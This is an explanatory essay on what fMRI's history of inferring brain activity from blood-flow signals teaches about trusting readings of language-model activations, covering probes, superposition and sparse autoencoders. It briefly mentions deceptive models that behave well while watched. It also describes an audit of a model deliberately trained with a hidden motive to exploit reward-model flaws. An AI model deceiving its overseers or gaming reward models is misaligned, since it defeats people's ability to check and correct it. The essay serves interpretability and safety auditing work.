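# What fMRI can teach about trusting readings of AI activations

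## What a brain scan and an activation reading each measure

A functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner records, from outside the skull, small changes in how much oxygen the blood in the brain carries. Researchers infer from those changes which parts of the brain were active, and from that activity what was going on in the person's mind. Researchers in the younger field of interpretability attempt something similar with artificial neural networks, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. They record the numbers a network computes between receiving a question and answering it, and try to work out from them what the network represents, believes or intends. It is still unclear how much to trust those readings, and brain imagers have worked on a similar question about their scans since the early 1990s.

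AI researchers themselves compare reading activations to brain scanning. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay from April 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes the field's goal as "the analogue of a highly precise and accurate MRI". He eventually wants to give each advanced model a "brain scan" that has a high chance of catching problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers would treat any problems they found and then scan again, as a doctor does with a patient. A deceptive model may well behave impeccably while people are watching, and Amodei compares relying on its behaviour to asking suspected terrorists whether they are terrorists. He estimates that a true "MRI for AI" is five to ten years away.

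A year later, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a tool for turning a model's internal numbers into readable text. The paper likens those numbers to neural activity in the human brain, in that both encode thoughts and are hard to decode. Anthropic had already used the tool in safety audits of two models before releasing them, so the quality of the readings had practical consequences.

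The borrowing also extends to methods. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on the exchange between neuroscience and machine learning, quotes a 2020 proposal by Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah and colleagues to treat single artificial neurons as "worthy of serious investigation". Neuroscientists responded enthusiastically and applied their own techniques, such as charting what one neuron responds to or silencing part of a network to see what stops working. The essay is fairly pessimistic about the results because these techniques struggle with complex systems, whether biological or artificial.

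The phrase "MRI for AI" doesn't distinguish structural MRI from fMRI. Structural MRI, which a doctor orders to look for a tumour, pictures anatomy, while fMRI tracks changes in the brain as a person does something. In a neural network, the nearest equivalent to anatomy is the weights, which are set in training and stay the same whatever the input, and the nearest equivalent to brain activity is the activations, which change with every word. Amodei's checkup looks for standing traits, as a structural scan might, but the readings at issue come from activations, so fMRI is the better precedent. Buxton, Griffeth and colleagues (2014), in *Variability of the coupling of blood flow and oxygen metabolism responses*, observed that the most established clinical use of fMRI was planning brain surgery, which requires knowing only where activity occurs. They attributed the method's small clinical impact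 partly to the difficulty of measuring how much activity occurs.

### From neurons to the BOLD signal

An MRI scanner measures a signal from hydrogen nuclei, which are abundant in body tissue. A strong magnetic field lines the nuclei up, a brief radio pulse tips them over, and they give off a signal that fades as they fall out of step. Anything that makes the local magnetic field uneven speeds up the fading. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, does this once it has given up its oxygen, so blood rich in deoxygenated haemoglobin produces a slightly weaker signal than oxygen-rich blood. The signal measured this way is called the blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. Koc, Rakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance*, credit Ogawa and colleagues with demonstrating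 the effect in animals in 1990.

An active brain region looks brighter because blood flow to it increases more than its oxygen use does. The signal first dips briefly, as working neurons use up oxygen and leave more deoxygenated haemoglobin behind. Then, within about two seconds, the small arteries widen and more blood flows in. Koc and colleagues put the typical increase in blood flow at 30 to 50% and the increase in oxygen use at only 10 to 15%. The extra blood flushes out deoxygenated haemoglobin, and the signal rises by about 0.6 to 0.8% of its baseline. It peaks four to six seconds after the neurons became active, returns to baseline after 12 to 20 seconds, and often falls below it for a while.

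Buxton and colleagues explain the oversupply as a precaution. Grey matter's oxygen reserve would last only about one second at the normal rate of use, so waiting for a shortage would be dangerous. Blood flow therefore increases in anticipation, in response to chemical signals that accompany the neural activity. Researchers call this link between neural activity and local blood flow neurovascular coupling, and they still disagree about how uniform it is across the brain.

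Buxton and colleagues also give a simple formula for the size of the response:

ΔS = A × (1 − 1/n − α) × (1 − F₀/F)

ΔS is the fractional change in the signal, and F₀ and F are the blood flow before and during the activity. The number n is the percentage rise in flow divided by the percentage rise in oxygen use. A grows with the amount of deoxygenated haemoglobin at rest and depends on the scanner settings, while α accounts for swelling of the veins. The paper's example of a strong response in the visual cortex has a 40% rise in flow and a 20% rise in oxygen use, so n = 2 and F₀/F = 1/1.4, or about 0.71. With A = 0.12 and α = 0.2, the formula gives 0.12 × 0.3 × 0.29, a signal change of about 1%.

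Two features of the formula make it harder to infer neural activity from the signal. The last bracket can never exceed 1, however much the flow rises, because fresh blood can only wash out the deoxygenated haemoglobin already there, so the signal flattens out at high flow. The rate of oxygen use (CMRO2 in the literature) tracks neural activity more closely than flow does, but it enters the formula only through the ratio n. The scanner measures only ΔS, which depends on several unknown quantities.

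Thinking tends to produce smaller changes than strong visual stimulation does. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, scanned 40 people during a calculation task and a control task. In the regions where calculation raised the BOLD signal, the signal rose by 0.37%, blood flow by 6.5% and oxygen use by 3.1%.

A change of a third of one percent is easy to miss, and things other than brain activity can easily produce one. Breathing alters the level of carbon dioxide in the blood, and carbon dioxide widens blood vessels, so a few deep breaths can shift the signal across the whole brain. Small head movements also produce spurious changes, and Koc and colleagues note that software rarely corrects them completely. Near the sinuses and ear canals, the signal can vanish, which affects regions involved in thought and emotion.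 An empty patch in those areas of a brain map may therefore reflect only a loss of signal, not a lack of brain activity.

The scanner also pools many cells into each measurement. It divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and records one value for each. Weldon and Olman (2020), in *Forging a path to mesoscopic imaging success*, give a typical voxel size of 2 to 4 millimetres per side and a density of roughly 50,000 neurons per cubic millimetre of cortex. At that density, a 3-millimetre voxel filled with grey matter contains about 1.35 million neurons, and a 2-millimetre one contains 400,000. The finest human scans use much smaller voxels. Knudsen, Lazarova and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the gap with invasive imaging*, used voxels 0.35 millimetres across, which hold roughly 2,000 neurons each. Even the neurons within one of these voxels can be doing quite different things.

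Because the signal is delayed and noisy, researchers rarely interpret it directly. They start from the timing of the task, for example 30 seconds of finger tapping followed by 30 seconds of rest, and blur it with a standard response curve to predict how the signal in an involved voxel should rise and fall. Then they fit the equation Y = Xβ + ε for each voxel. Y is the measured signal over time, X holds the predicted signal along with unwanted influences such as head motion, β holds the weights that give the best fit, and ε is what remains unexplained. The coloured patches on a published brain map mark voxels where the weight for the task passed a statistical threshold. They summarize a fitted model of blood oxygenation, though this is not obvious from the map.

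### From text to activations

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, meaning an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. One, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other, a small feed-forward network, works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an adjustment and adds it:

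new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

At each token, every layer adds to a running total that researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and uses the scores to pick the next token.

An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers and a residual stream 768 numbers wide, so a text of 1,000 tokens produces 12,000 activations, or a little over nine million numbers. Today's models are much bigger, but a few lines of code can still copy the numbers out as the model runs. These are the exact numbers the next layer takes as input, and there is no lag to correct for. Anyone can check a recording by running the model on the same text again.

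Recording a network's activations exactly does not explain what the numbers represent. According to Amodei, researchers found some artificial neurons that each stood for a single concept, but the vast majority were "an incoherent pastiche of many different words and concepts". This is called superposition. The network spreads its concepts over overlapping combinations of neurons, which lets it express more concepts than it has neurons. A better scanner can reduce the mixing in a voxel, which is partly due to the scanner's coarseness, but exact recording does not undo superposition because the mixing is part of how the network stores information.

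### The linear probe

The probe is the simplest tool for getting from activations to concepts. It is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label from activations. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, trace the idea to neuroscience, where researchers were training classifiers on brain activity by the early 2000s. Several groups applied it to artificial networks around 2016. In both fields, researchers choose a property of the inputs that can be defined without looking inside the system, present many inputs, record the activity each one evokes, and train the classifier to predict the property from that activity.

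A linear probe does this with a weighted sum:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a number that sets the threshold. The dot means multiplying each number in h by the matching weight and adding up the results. Training finds the w and b that best separate the labelled examples.

Suppose a toy model has activations of only four numbers, and a probe for whether a text is in French has learned the weights w = (1.0, −0.5, 0, 0.25) and the bias b = −1.2. One text produces the activation h = (0.8, −1.2, 0.5, 2.0). The weighted sum is 0.8 + 0.6 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.9, and the score is 1.9 − 1.2 = 0.7. A second text produces h = (0.2, 0.4, 1.5, 0.8), which gives a weighted sum of 0.2 − 0.2 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 and a score of −1.0. The probe classifies the first text as French and the second as not French. The logistic function converts the scores to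 probabilities of about 67% and 27% that the texts are in French. The third number in each activation doesn't affect the score because its weight is zero. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far along that direction an activation lies.

The usual fMRI analysis, Y = Xβ + ε, predicts the signal from the task, which makes it an encoder in the terms of Ivanova and colleagues. A probe is a decoder, because it predicts the label from the activity. An encoder shows how much of the activity a property accounts for, but a decoder can succeed even when the property accounts for almost none of it, because the classifier can learn to ignore everything else. A probe for French could therefore be perfectly accurate even if the model's activations were almost entirely about other things.

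Restricting the probe to a weighted sum limits how much of the computation it can do itself, though a more powerful classifier would often score higher. Ivanova and colleagues illustrate the reason for this limit with an example that neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". The retina's activity contains enough information to identify the object in view, and a sufficiently powerful classifier could extract it. Nobody concludes that the retina recognises objects, because the classifier would be doing the recognising. Many neuroscientists have also defended linear probes because a weighted sum resembles what the next stage of processing could compute, but the resemblance is loose, since both neurons and network layers also perform operations that no weighted sum can reproduce.

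### Two inferences

Going from a recording to a statement such as "this person is doing sums" or "this model believes it is talking to a child" can require two separate inferences. The first is from the recorded signal to the underlying activity, and the second is from that activity to a named concept, process or belief.

The calculation task illustrates both inferences. The scanner measured a signal 0.37% higher than in the control task. The first inference is that neurons in those regions were working harder. Epp and colleagues could check this because they had measured oxygen use separately, and it had risen there too. The second inference would be that the regions perform arithmetic. Even an excellent measurement of oxygen use could not support that, because people who calculate also concentrate and hold numbers in memory, and either could account for the extra activity.

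A mistake in the first inference can cause a mistake in the second. Knudsen and colleagues showed volunteers flashing checkerboards and examined how the signal varied with depth in the primary visual cortex. The signal peaked in the fourth of the six cortical layers. Animal research has found that signals from the senses mainly reach the middle layers, while signals returning from other parts of the cortex end in the deep and outer layers, so the researchers interpreted the peak as incoming visual information. Then they deliberately drew one boundary of the cortex in slightly the wrong place. The same data now seemed to peak in the deep layers, which would naturally be interpreted as activity coming from elsewhere in the cortex.

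Ivanova and colleagues describe an early result from probing. In 2016 Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio trained linear classifiers on the successive layers of networks that recognise objects in images. The deeper the layer, the more easily a linear classifier could tell the objects apart. The classifiers took the networks' activity itself as input, so they didn't need the first inference, from a measurement to the activity behind it.

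The network computes every layer from the image, so no layer can contain information about the object that the image lacked. In deeper layers, that information was easier to extract with a weighted sum. Whether this supports the second inference, that the deeper layers represent objects and the early ones do not, depends on what one means by "represent". The accuracy of a probe also does not show whether the network goes on to use the information.

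AI researchers can record a model's activations perfectly, so plain probes avoid the problems that blood flow, head motion and coarse voxels cause in fMRI. But researchers who use probes face the same difficulty as brain imagers in identifying what the activity represents, and perfect recording does not reduce it.

Several newer tools do not get the full benefit of the perfect recording. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) lists the words that an activation, on average, disposes a model to say. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses one model to turn an activation into text and another to turn the text back into an activation. Someone who uses these tools sees a list of features, a list of words or a paragraph of prose in place of the activation, and this substitute may have dropped or added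 something. It is an approximation that stands between the researcher and the activation, roughly as blood stands between the researcher and the neurons in a brain scan.

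## Checking the blood-flow signal against more direct measurements

Researchers can test the inference from the BOLD signal to neural activity by putting an electrode into an animal's brain and scanning the animal at the same time. This is technically awkward because the scanner switches magnetic fields on and off throughout a scan, which interferes with the tiny voltages the electrode measures. Nobody managed it until fMRI was about ten years old.

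### Electrodes inside the scanner

Logothetis, Pauls and colleagues (2001), in *Neurophysiological investigation of the basis of the fMRI signal*, reported the first simultaneous recordings of fMRI signals and the electrical activity of neurons. They built electrodes and a system to cancel interference from the scanner, then recorded from the primary visual cortex of ten anaesthetised monkeys in 619 experiments. In each experiment, a rotating chequerboard appeared for up to 24 seconds.

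The electrode picked up two kinds of activity. One was spikes, the brief pulses that neurons send to one another, from cells within about 0.2 millimetres of its tip. The other was the local field potential, a slower fluctuation in voltage that comes mostly from signals arriving at cells within a few millimetres of the tip. Roughly, spikes are a region's output, while the field potential reflects its input and internal processing.

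The researchers estimated how the BOLD signal responds to a short burst of neural activity, then used that response curve to predict the BOLD signal from each trial's neural recording. On average, predictions from the field potential accounted for 52% of the variation in the measured BOLD signal, and predictions from spikes accounted for 45%.

That gap is fairly small, but about a quarter of the recordings gave stronger evidence. In these, spiking increased when the chequerboard appeared and returned to baseline within two to four seconds, even though the chequerboard was still there. The field potential and the BOLD signal both stayed high. The team never saw the opposite pattern. The field potential might have matched the BOLD signal better merely because it gathers signals from a wider area, so the team also added up about 100 spike recordings from a grid of electrodes covering a comparable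 area. The combined spikes still showed no sustained response. A bright region on a brain map may therefore be receiving and processing signals without sending out any more than usual.

In one good session the field potential predicted 90% of the variation in BOLD, but on average it predicted only about half. The response curve differed between animals, and even between sites, whereas a typical fMRI analysis applies one standard curve throughout the brain. The predictions also got worse the longer the chequerboard stayed on. The faintest chequerboard already produced about half the maximum BOLD response, and neural activity increased with contrast at a different rate from BOLD. A BOLD response twice as large therefore does not necessarily mean twice the neural activity.

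BOLD was also much noisier than the neural signals. Logothetis and colleagues warned that a brain map could miss a region whose neurons were responding strongly. We can't tell from their results how often that happens, because they analysed only voxels whose signal had clearly followed the chequerboard. The 52% figure comes from one region, under anaesthesia, in places where BOLD was already known to respond.

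In 2009 Yevgeniy Sirotin and Aniruddha Das described changes in blood supply that local neural activity did not predict. They trained monkeys to fix their gaze on a small light at regular intervals in an otherwise dark room. A camera tracked blood in the visual cortex through a window in the skull, while an electrode recorded the neurons. Fresh blood arrived in rhythm with the trials, as if to prepare the cortex for a visual stimulus, and neither spikes nor field potentials accounted for it. The camera measured blood near the surface of the brain, which isn't quite the same as the BOLD signal. But many fMRI experiments also run trials at regular intervals, so researchers could easily mistake blood that arrives on schedule for a response to the stimulus.

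In 2010, Jin Hyung Lee and colleagues gave excitatory neurons in the motor cortex of rats a light-sensitive protein, then used light to activate those neurons inside the scanner. The BOLD signal rose there with its usual delay, and it also rose in the thalamus, a deeper structure connected to the motor cortex. Activity in excitatory neurons is therefore enough to produce a BOLD response. The experiment does not show whether every BOLD response comes from such activity, and Sirotin and Das's result suggests that some do not.

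Research on mice may explain part of the mismatch. The Simons Foundation's *Deciphering the Link Between Neural Activity and Blood Flow in the Brain* (2026) recounts that two decades of studies had suggested that the relationship between neural activity and blood flow varies with the brain region and the animal's mental state. Landemard and colleagues (2026), in *Brainwide blood volume reflects opposing neural populations*, observed that these studies had treated all neurons as one group. They recorded neurons and blood volume in mice, using whisker movement as a sign of arousal. Some neurons fire more when a mouse moves its whiskers and others fire less, and the two groups have different relationships with the blood supply. When the groups were separated, the relationship was consistent across brain regions.

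This finding makes the coupling between neural activity and blood flow look more regular, but it also means that the blood supply can change while total firing stays the same, if one group of neurons becomes more active and the other becomes equally less active. Landemard told The Transmitter that the blood signal "reflects more than just bulk firing rate", and Landemard's colleague Matteo Carandini said that this makes fMRI trickier to interpret. The same mechanism might also explain Sirotin and Das's result, since a monkey waiting for the next trial is presumably more alert. Testing this would require recording both groups of neurons during the monkeys' task.

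### How BOLD can fall while oxygen use rises

Researchers can rarely put electrodes into healthy people, so studies of human brains usually compare BOLD with oxygen use instead. The best way to measure oxygen use is positron emission tomography (PET) with radioactive oxygen. This requires an on-site particle accelerator, three short-lived tracers and blood samples from an artery, so many groups prefer to estimate oxygen use from MRI measurements and a model of how those measurements are related.

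The usual choice is the Davis model, which dates from 1998:

ΔS/S₀ = M × [1 − (F/F₀)^(α−β) × (R/R₀)^β]

Here ΔS/S₀ is the fractional change in the BOLD signal, F/F₀ is blood flow relative to baseline, and R/R₀ is oxygen use (CMRO2) relative to baseline. M is the largest possible increase in the signal, which would occur if all the haemoglobin became fully oxygenated. The exponent α describes how much blood volume grows with flow, and β depends on the anatomy of the small vessels. Because α is smaller than β, the exponent on flow is negative, so more flow raises the signal, while more oxygen use lowers it.

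The model requires a value of M for each person. The original method was to have people breathe air with added carbon dioxide, which increases blood flow while leaving oxygen use roughly unchanged. The researcher can then set R/R₀ to 1, which leaves M as the only unknown. With α = 0.23 and β = 1.3, for example, a 40% rise in flow that increases the signal by 1.66% gives an M of 5.5%. Once M is known, the researcher can measure the signal and the flow during a task and solve the equation for oxygen use.

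Epp and colleagues use the model to illustrate how BOLD can mislead. Their example has typical parameters from earlier calibration studies: M = 5.5%, α = 0.23 and β = 1.3. Suppose that flow rises by only 5% while oxygen use rises by 23%:

1.05^(−1.07) = 0.949

1.23^1.3 = 1.309

ΔS/S₀ = 5.5% × (1 − 0.949 × 1.309) = −1.3%

Someone who saw only the BOLD signal would conclude that this tissue had become less active, although it was using nearly a quarter more oxygen. If flow had risen by 46%, twice as much as oxygen use, the same equation would give a BOLD increase of 0.7%. For this increase in oxygen use, the BOLD change goes from negative to positive when flow rises by about 29%.

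The size of the drop depends heavily on the parameters. Epp and colleagues later estimated them from their own participants and got α = 0.38 and M = 11.2%. With those values and the same β, the signal in the example would still fall, but by 2.8% instead of 1.3%.

The example is also rather extreme, since the calculation task raised oxygen use by only about 3% in the regions where BOLD rose. The model shows that BOLD and oxygen use can move in opposite directions, but finding out how often they do so in a working brain requires measurements, and changes of a few percent are hard to measure.

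### How often the signs disagree

Epp and colleagues estimated oxygen use separately from the Davis model, by multiplying blood flow, the oxygen content of arterial blood, and the fraction of that oxygen the tissue extracts. They measured flow by magnetically labelling blood on its way to the brain. They calculated the extracted fraction from the amount of deoxygenated haemoglobin and the blood volume in each voxel, measuring the volume with an injected contrast agent.

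In the regions where calculation lowered the BOLD signal, the signal fell by an average of 0.26%, but neither blood flow nor oxygen use changed measurably. Many of these regions belong to the default mode network, whose BOLD signal typically drops when people start a demanding task. Neuroscientists have often interpreted such drops as reduced activity, with some support from electrode recordings in monkeys, which have tied negative BOLD responses in the visual cortex to neurons firing below their resting rate.

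Thirty of the 40 participants also did a task in which they recalled events from their own lives. Recall raised the BOLD signal in parts of the default mode network where calculation lowered it, so the researchers could compare positive and negative responses in the same voxels. The table gives the average changes relative to the control task.

| Task | BOLD signal | Blood flow | Oxygen use |
|---|---|---|---|
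| Recalling events | +0.32% | +5.94% | +3.54% |
| Calculation | −0.29% | −0.47% | +1.68% |

Estimated oxygen use in these voxels rose both when people remembered and when they calculated. The BOLD signal rose during the memory task but fell during calculation, so on its own it would suggest that the voxels became less active when people calculated. Unusual blood vessels can't easily explain the mismatch, because the same vessels responded normally during the memory task.

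The most widely reported result came from individual voxels. When Epp and colleagues compared calculation with the control task, oxygen use had moved in the opposite direction to BOLD in 31% of the voxels with a positive response and 66% of those with a negative one. They called these voxels discordant and put their overall share at about 40%. In a smaller replication with ten people and better-matched voxel sizes, the discordant share was 40% for both kinds of response. The share for positive responses varied with the comparison, from 12% for memory versus the control task to 36% for calculation versus rest.

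Discordant voxels were as common among strong BOLD responses as among weak ones, so ignoring weak responses would not eliminate discordant voxels. Epp and colleagues suggest that the tissue in these voxels meets extra demand mainly by taking more oxygen from the blood it already receives. At baseline, this tissue extracted a smaller fraction of the available oxygen, which would leave more to extract when demand rises.

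In 40% of the study's responding voxels, the BOLD signal and an estimate of oxygen use changed in opposite directions. The Technical University of Munich, where some of the researchers work, publicised the study in *Why blood flow is not a reliable indicator of the brain's energy* (2025) with the much stronger claim that "40 percent of MRI signals do not correspond to actual brain activity". The study did not measure neural activity.

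### How good was the estimate of oxygen use?

A disagreement counts against BOLD only if the estimate is accurate, and there are good reasons to doubt that it was accurate enough in single voxels. Every quantity used to calculate it added error. To reduce the noise, Epp and colleagues calculated the change in deoxygenated haemoglobin in each voxel from the BOLD signal itself, so the estimate was not independent of the signal it was compared with.

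With the study's scanner settings and average baseline values, a BOLD rise of 0.4% corresponds to a fall of about 2.5% in deoxygenated haemoglobin. If blood volume stays the same, the estimated fraction of oxygen extracted from the blood also falls by 2.5%. Flow then has to increase by at least 2.6% for oxygen use to rise. A voxel with this BOLD rise would therefore count as discordant if its measured flow increased by 2% but not if it increased by 3%, and flow is difficult to measure that precisely in a single voxel.

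A chance error in the BOLD signal also pushes the estimate of oxygen use in the opposite direction, which can create a false disagreement between them. This was probably a smaller problem than the noise in the flow measurement, because BOLD was steadier. Epp and colleagues also compared their shortcut's estimates with ones that did not use BOLD, and the overall patterns were very similar.

In 2026 the neuroscientist Alexander Huth simulated how much discordance noise alone would produce. He used the study's effect sizes, made BOLD and oxygen use agree perfectly, and added moderate noise. About 40% of the simulated voxels were discordant.

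A simple calculation makes this less surprising. Suppose that oxygen use really rises by 3% in every voxel where BOLD rises, and that each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 6%. About 31% of the estimates would then be negative, even though oxygen use had not fallen in any of those voxels. That happens to match the figure for positive responses, but the 6% is only illustrative. Huth's result also depends on the amount of noise assumed. It shows that noise could have produced the 40%, but finding out whether it did requires looking at the actual data.

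*Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty* (Goltermann and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data that Epp and colleagues had made public. Complete data were available for 38 of the 40 participants. When Goltermann and colleagues classified voxels by the group average, as the original study had, about 35% were discordant. Because a few people with very low values can make a group average negative, they also looked at how much the participants differed.

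People differed a great deal in how much their oxygen use changed. In a typical voxel with a clear BOLD response, the standard deviation of this change across people was 3.7 times the average change, compared with 1.6 times for BOLD. With 38 people, the average change in oxygen use is therefore about 1.7 standard errors from zero, short of the usual threshold for significance, while the average for BOLD is 3.8 standard errors from zero. This comparison favors BOLD somewhat, because the researchers selected these voxels for their clear BOLD responses. Across the whole cortex, the two ratios were much closer, at 4.7 for oxygen use and 3.7 for BOLD.

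Goltermann and colleagues then classified a voxel only if its change in oxygen use was statistically significant, with a correction for testing thousands of voxels at once. They could not classify 77.2% of the responding voxels. The rest divided very unevenly:

| BOLD response | Same direction as oxygen use | Opposite direction | No significant change in oxygen use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 26.0% | 0.4% | 73.6% |
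| Negative | 1.7% | 14.6% | 83.7% |

For positive responses, the original paper's concern looks badly overstated, because BOLD and oxygen use nearly always rose together where the data were clear enough to tell. But about nine in ten of the negative voxels that Goltermann and colleagues could classify were discordant, so their reanalysis, despite its title, supports the original paper's concern about negative responses. They acknowledge that these responses remain hard to interpret.

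They also ran a stricter test of whether the two signs agreed in significantly more or fewer than half of the participants. It classified only 65 of 19,190 voxels as concordant and ten as discordant. In the reviews eLife published with the paper, one reviewer objected that this test ignores the size of each change and gives too much weight to values near zero. The objection seems right, and we can learn little about the brain from a test that classifies so few voxels.

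Another reviewer pointed out that a non-significant change is not the same as no change, and that oxygen use may really have stayed the same in some of the unclassified voxels. A BOLD response in those voxels would still break the usual link between the signal and neural activity, because it would occur without any change in oxygen use. The 77.2% is therefore not the share of voxels in which BOLD was shown to match oxygen use.

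A significance test also can't rule out an error that affects every participant in the same way, and scanning more people would only make the wrong result look more certain. The contrast agent measures all the blood in a voxel, including the blood in arteries, whereas the BOLD signal comes mainly from veins and capillaries. The scanner waited 1.8 seconds after labelling the blood before measuring flow, and a reviewer suspected that this was too long for such young participants, whose blood reaches the brain sooner. In voxels with a lot of arterial blood, the volume estimate could then be too high and the flow estimate too low. This could also explain some of the 14.6%, so the evidence against negative BOLD responses isn't conclusive.

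The same reviews mention a critique by Chen and colleagues in Nature Neuroscience, which published the original study, and objections to how Epp and colleagues selected their voxels. For now, an increase in BOLD is reasonable evidence that a region is using more oxygen, but a decrease is poor evidence that it is using less.

Much of the trouble came from checking BOLD against a measurement that was also indirect, and noisier than BOLD. When two such measurements disagree, it is hard to tell which is wrong. Interpretability researchers can compare a reconstructed activation with the original, but to check a reading of what a model believes or intends, they usually rely on human-written labels or another model's judgement. Either may be less accurate than the reading.

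### What survives averaging within a voxel

Even if BOLD tracked the total neural activity in a voxel perfectly, it would miss any information in how that activity was divided among the neurons. For example, the total is eight whether one neuron fires three times and its neighbour five, or the first fires six times and its neighbour twice.

Guest and Love (2017) argue in *What the success of brain imaging implies about the neural code* that at least part of the neural code must survive the averaging in fMRI. Scans can recover similarities between the things people see. For example, the activity pattern evoked by a picture of a cat resembles the one evoked by a dog more than the one evoked by a truck. Scans could not recover these similarities if the brain stored everything in a form that averaging destroys.

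Neurons with similar preferences therefore have to sit near one another, at least to some extent. Guest and Love compare them to red and yellow pixels. Averaging over large squares preserves a gradual change from red on one side of an image to yellow on the other, but if the two colours alternate within every square, all the squares turn the same orange. Smaller squares would preserve more detail, as would smaller voxels. An experiment on macaques that combined fMRI with single-cell recordings fits this account, because features whose neurons were poorly clustered were harder to decode from BOLD.

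fMRI could also miss differences in timing. Some neurons might signal a stronger stimulus by firing in tighter bursts without firing more often overall. BOLD adds up activity over seconds, so it would give the same result for both patterns. The success of fMRI doesn't rule out such codes, so a scan that finds no difference between two mental states may have missed a difference of this kind.

Guest and Love's other condition is functional smoothness, which means that similar inputs lead to similar patterns of activity. It concerns the code itself and would apply even if the voxels were infinitely small. They measure it by correlating, across many pairs of inputs, the similarity of the two inputs with the similarity of the patterns they produce.

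One of their examples of a code without this property comes from the design of experiments. Take three features, each either present (+1) or absent (−1). The code records a constant 1, the three features, and every product of two or three of them, which makes eight numbers. An input with none of the features gives

(1, −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, −1)

and an input with only the first feature gives

(1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1, 1, 1).

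The inputs differ in one feature out of three. Multiplying the matching numbers in their patterns and adding the results gives 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. By this measure the patterns have nothing in common, and the same is true of every other pair of inputs. Each pattern still identifies its input perfectly, so no information is lost, but comparing patterns would not show which inputs were alike.

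A linear probe would also fail to generalize with a code like this. With enough labelled examples, it could learn to classify all eight patterns correctly. If it trained on only seven, it would classify those perfectly but have no basis for classifying the eighth. The weights would come from patterns that have nothing in common with the eighth, so the weighted sum for that pattern would normally be zero.

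Guest and Love then looked for functional smoothness in artificial neural networks. They began by giving 100 untrained networks with random weights increasingly distorted versions of a single input. The correlation between input similarity and pattern similarity was 0.86 after one layer but only 0.22 after eight. Small differences between inputs grew from layer to layer until similar inputs could produce almost unrelated patterns.

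They also tested Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, on 40 photographs of banjos, guitars, mopeds, sports cars, lions, tigers, robins and partridges. In a middle layer, the activity followed broad groupings, so the activity for lions was more like the activity for robins than for guitars. In a later layer, two photographs of tigers still produced similar activity, but most of the other similarities had gone. For example, the activity for mopeds was no more like the activity for sports cars than for robins.

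If later stages of the human visual system work in a similar way, fMRI should work less well there, and Guest and Love cite some evidence that it does. This prediction relies on a loose analogy between network layers and brain regions, but the finding about the network itself does not.

Guest and Love compared the activity of the network's units directly, so blurring from blood flow or voxels can't explain why the similarities disappeared. The network was trained only to tell the categories apart, and a language model trained to predict text may well keep more of the similarities between them. But where a layer has lost those similarities, any tool that relies on similar inputs having similar activations will fail, even with a perfect recording.

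## How faithfully the reading tools reproduce activations

Researchers have the original activation, so they can measure how much of it is recoverable from a reading tool's output. Developers train SAEs and NLAs to make that recovery as accurate as possible. The J-lens has a different purpose, and its readings cover only a small part of an activation.

### Sparse autoencoders

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, trace the design of SAEs to superposition, the hypothesis that each activation mixes a few directions from a very long list. Training an SAE is an attempt to find the directions on that list.

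The SAE first computes a strength for every feature (f₁, f₂ and so on), none of which can be negative. Then it multiplies each feature's direction (d₁, d₂ and so on) by its strength and adds up the results:

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here ĥ is the reconstruction of the activation h, and b is a fixed vector. In the classic design, training minimises

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty for using features, weighted by λ.

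The penalty on feature strengths determines what an SAE discards. Suppose an activation contains an amount c of a feature whose direction has length 1 and doesn't overlap with the others. The best strength is the f that minimises (c − f)² + λf, which is c − λ/2, or zero if c is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature present at 2.0 gets a strength of 1.8, and one present at 0.15 disappears. Newer designs limit the number of active features in other ways and mostly avoid this shrinkage, but they still drop weak features. Researchers can calculate the leftover error, h − ĥ, exactly, but it has no labels, so they can't easily tell what it contains.

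An SAE can also miss a concept because the concept was rare in its training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had AI agents audit a model with a hidden motive. Its developers had taught it to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. An SAE trained on generic text had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that linked them.

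If SAEs isolate a model's concepts, a probe that reads SAE features should need fewer examples, and be less harmed by mislabelled ones, than a probe that reads the raw activation. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on more than 100 classification tasks under difficult conditions, including scarce data and wrong labels. The SAE probes did better on some tasks, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement, plausibly because a probe on the raw activation can use information the SAE dropped. Unlike probes, SAEs can still turn up a concept nobody thought to look for.

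The loss doesn't reward features for being understandable to people. Someone has to name each feature afterwards, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most, and Šekrst and Geld point out that a name can fit those texts but fail on others. A low loss doesn't show whether the names are right, especially since SAEs also produce plausible-looking features from networks with random weights.

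### The Jacobian lens

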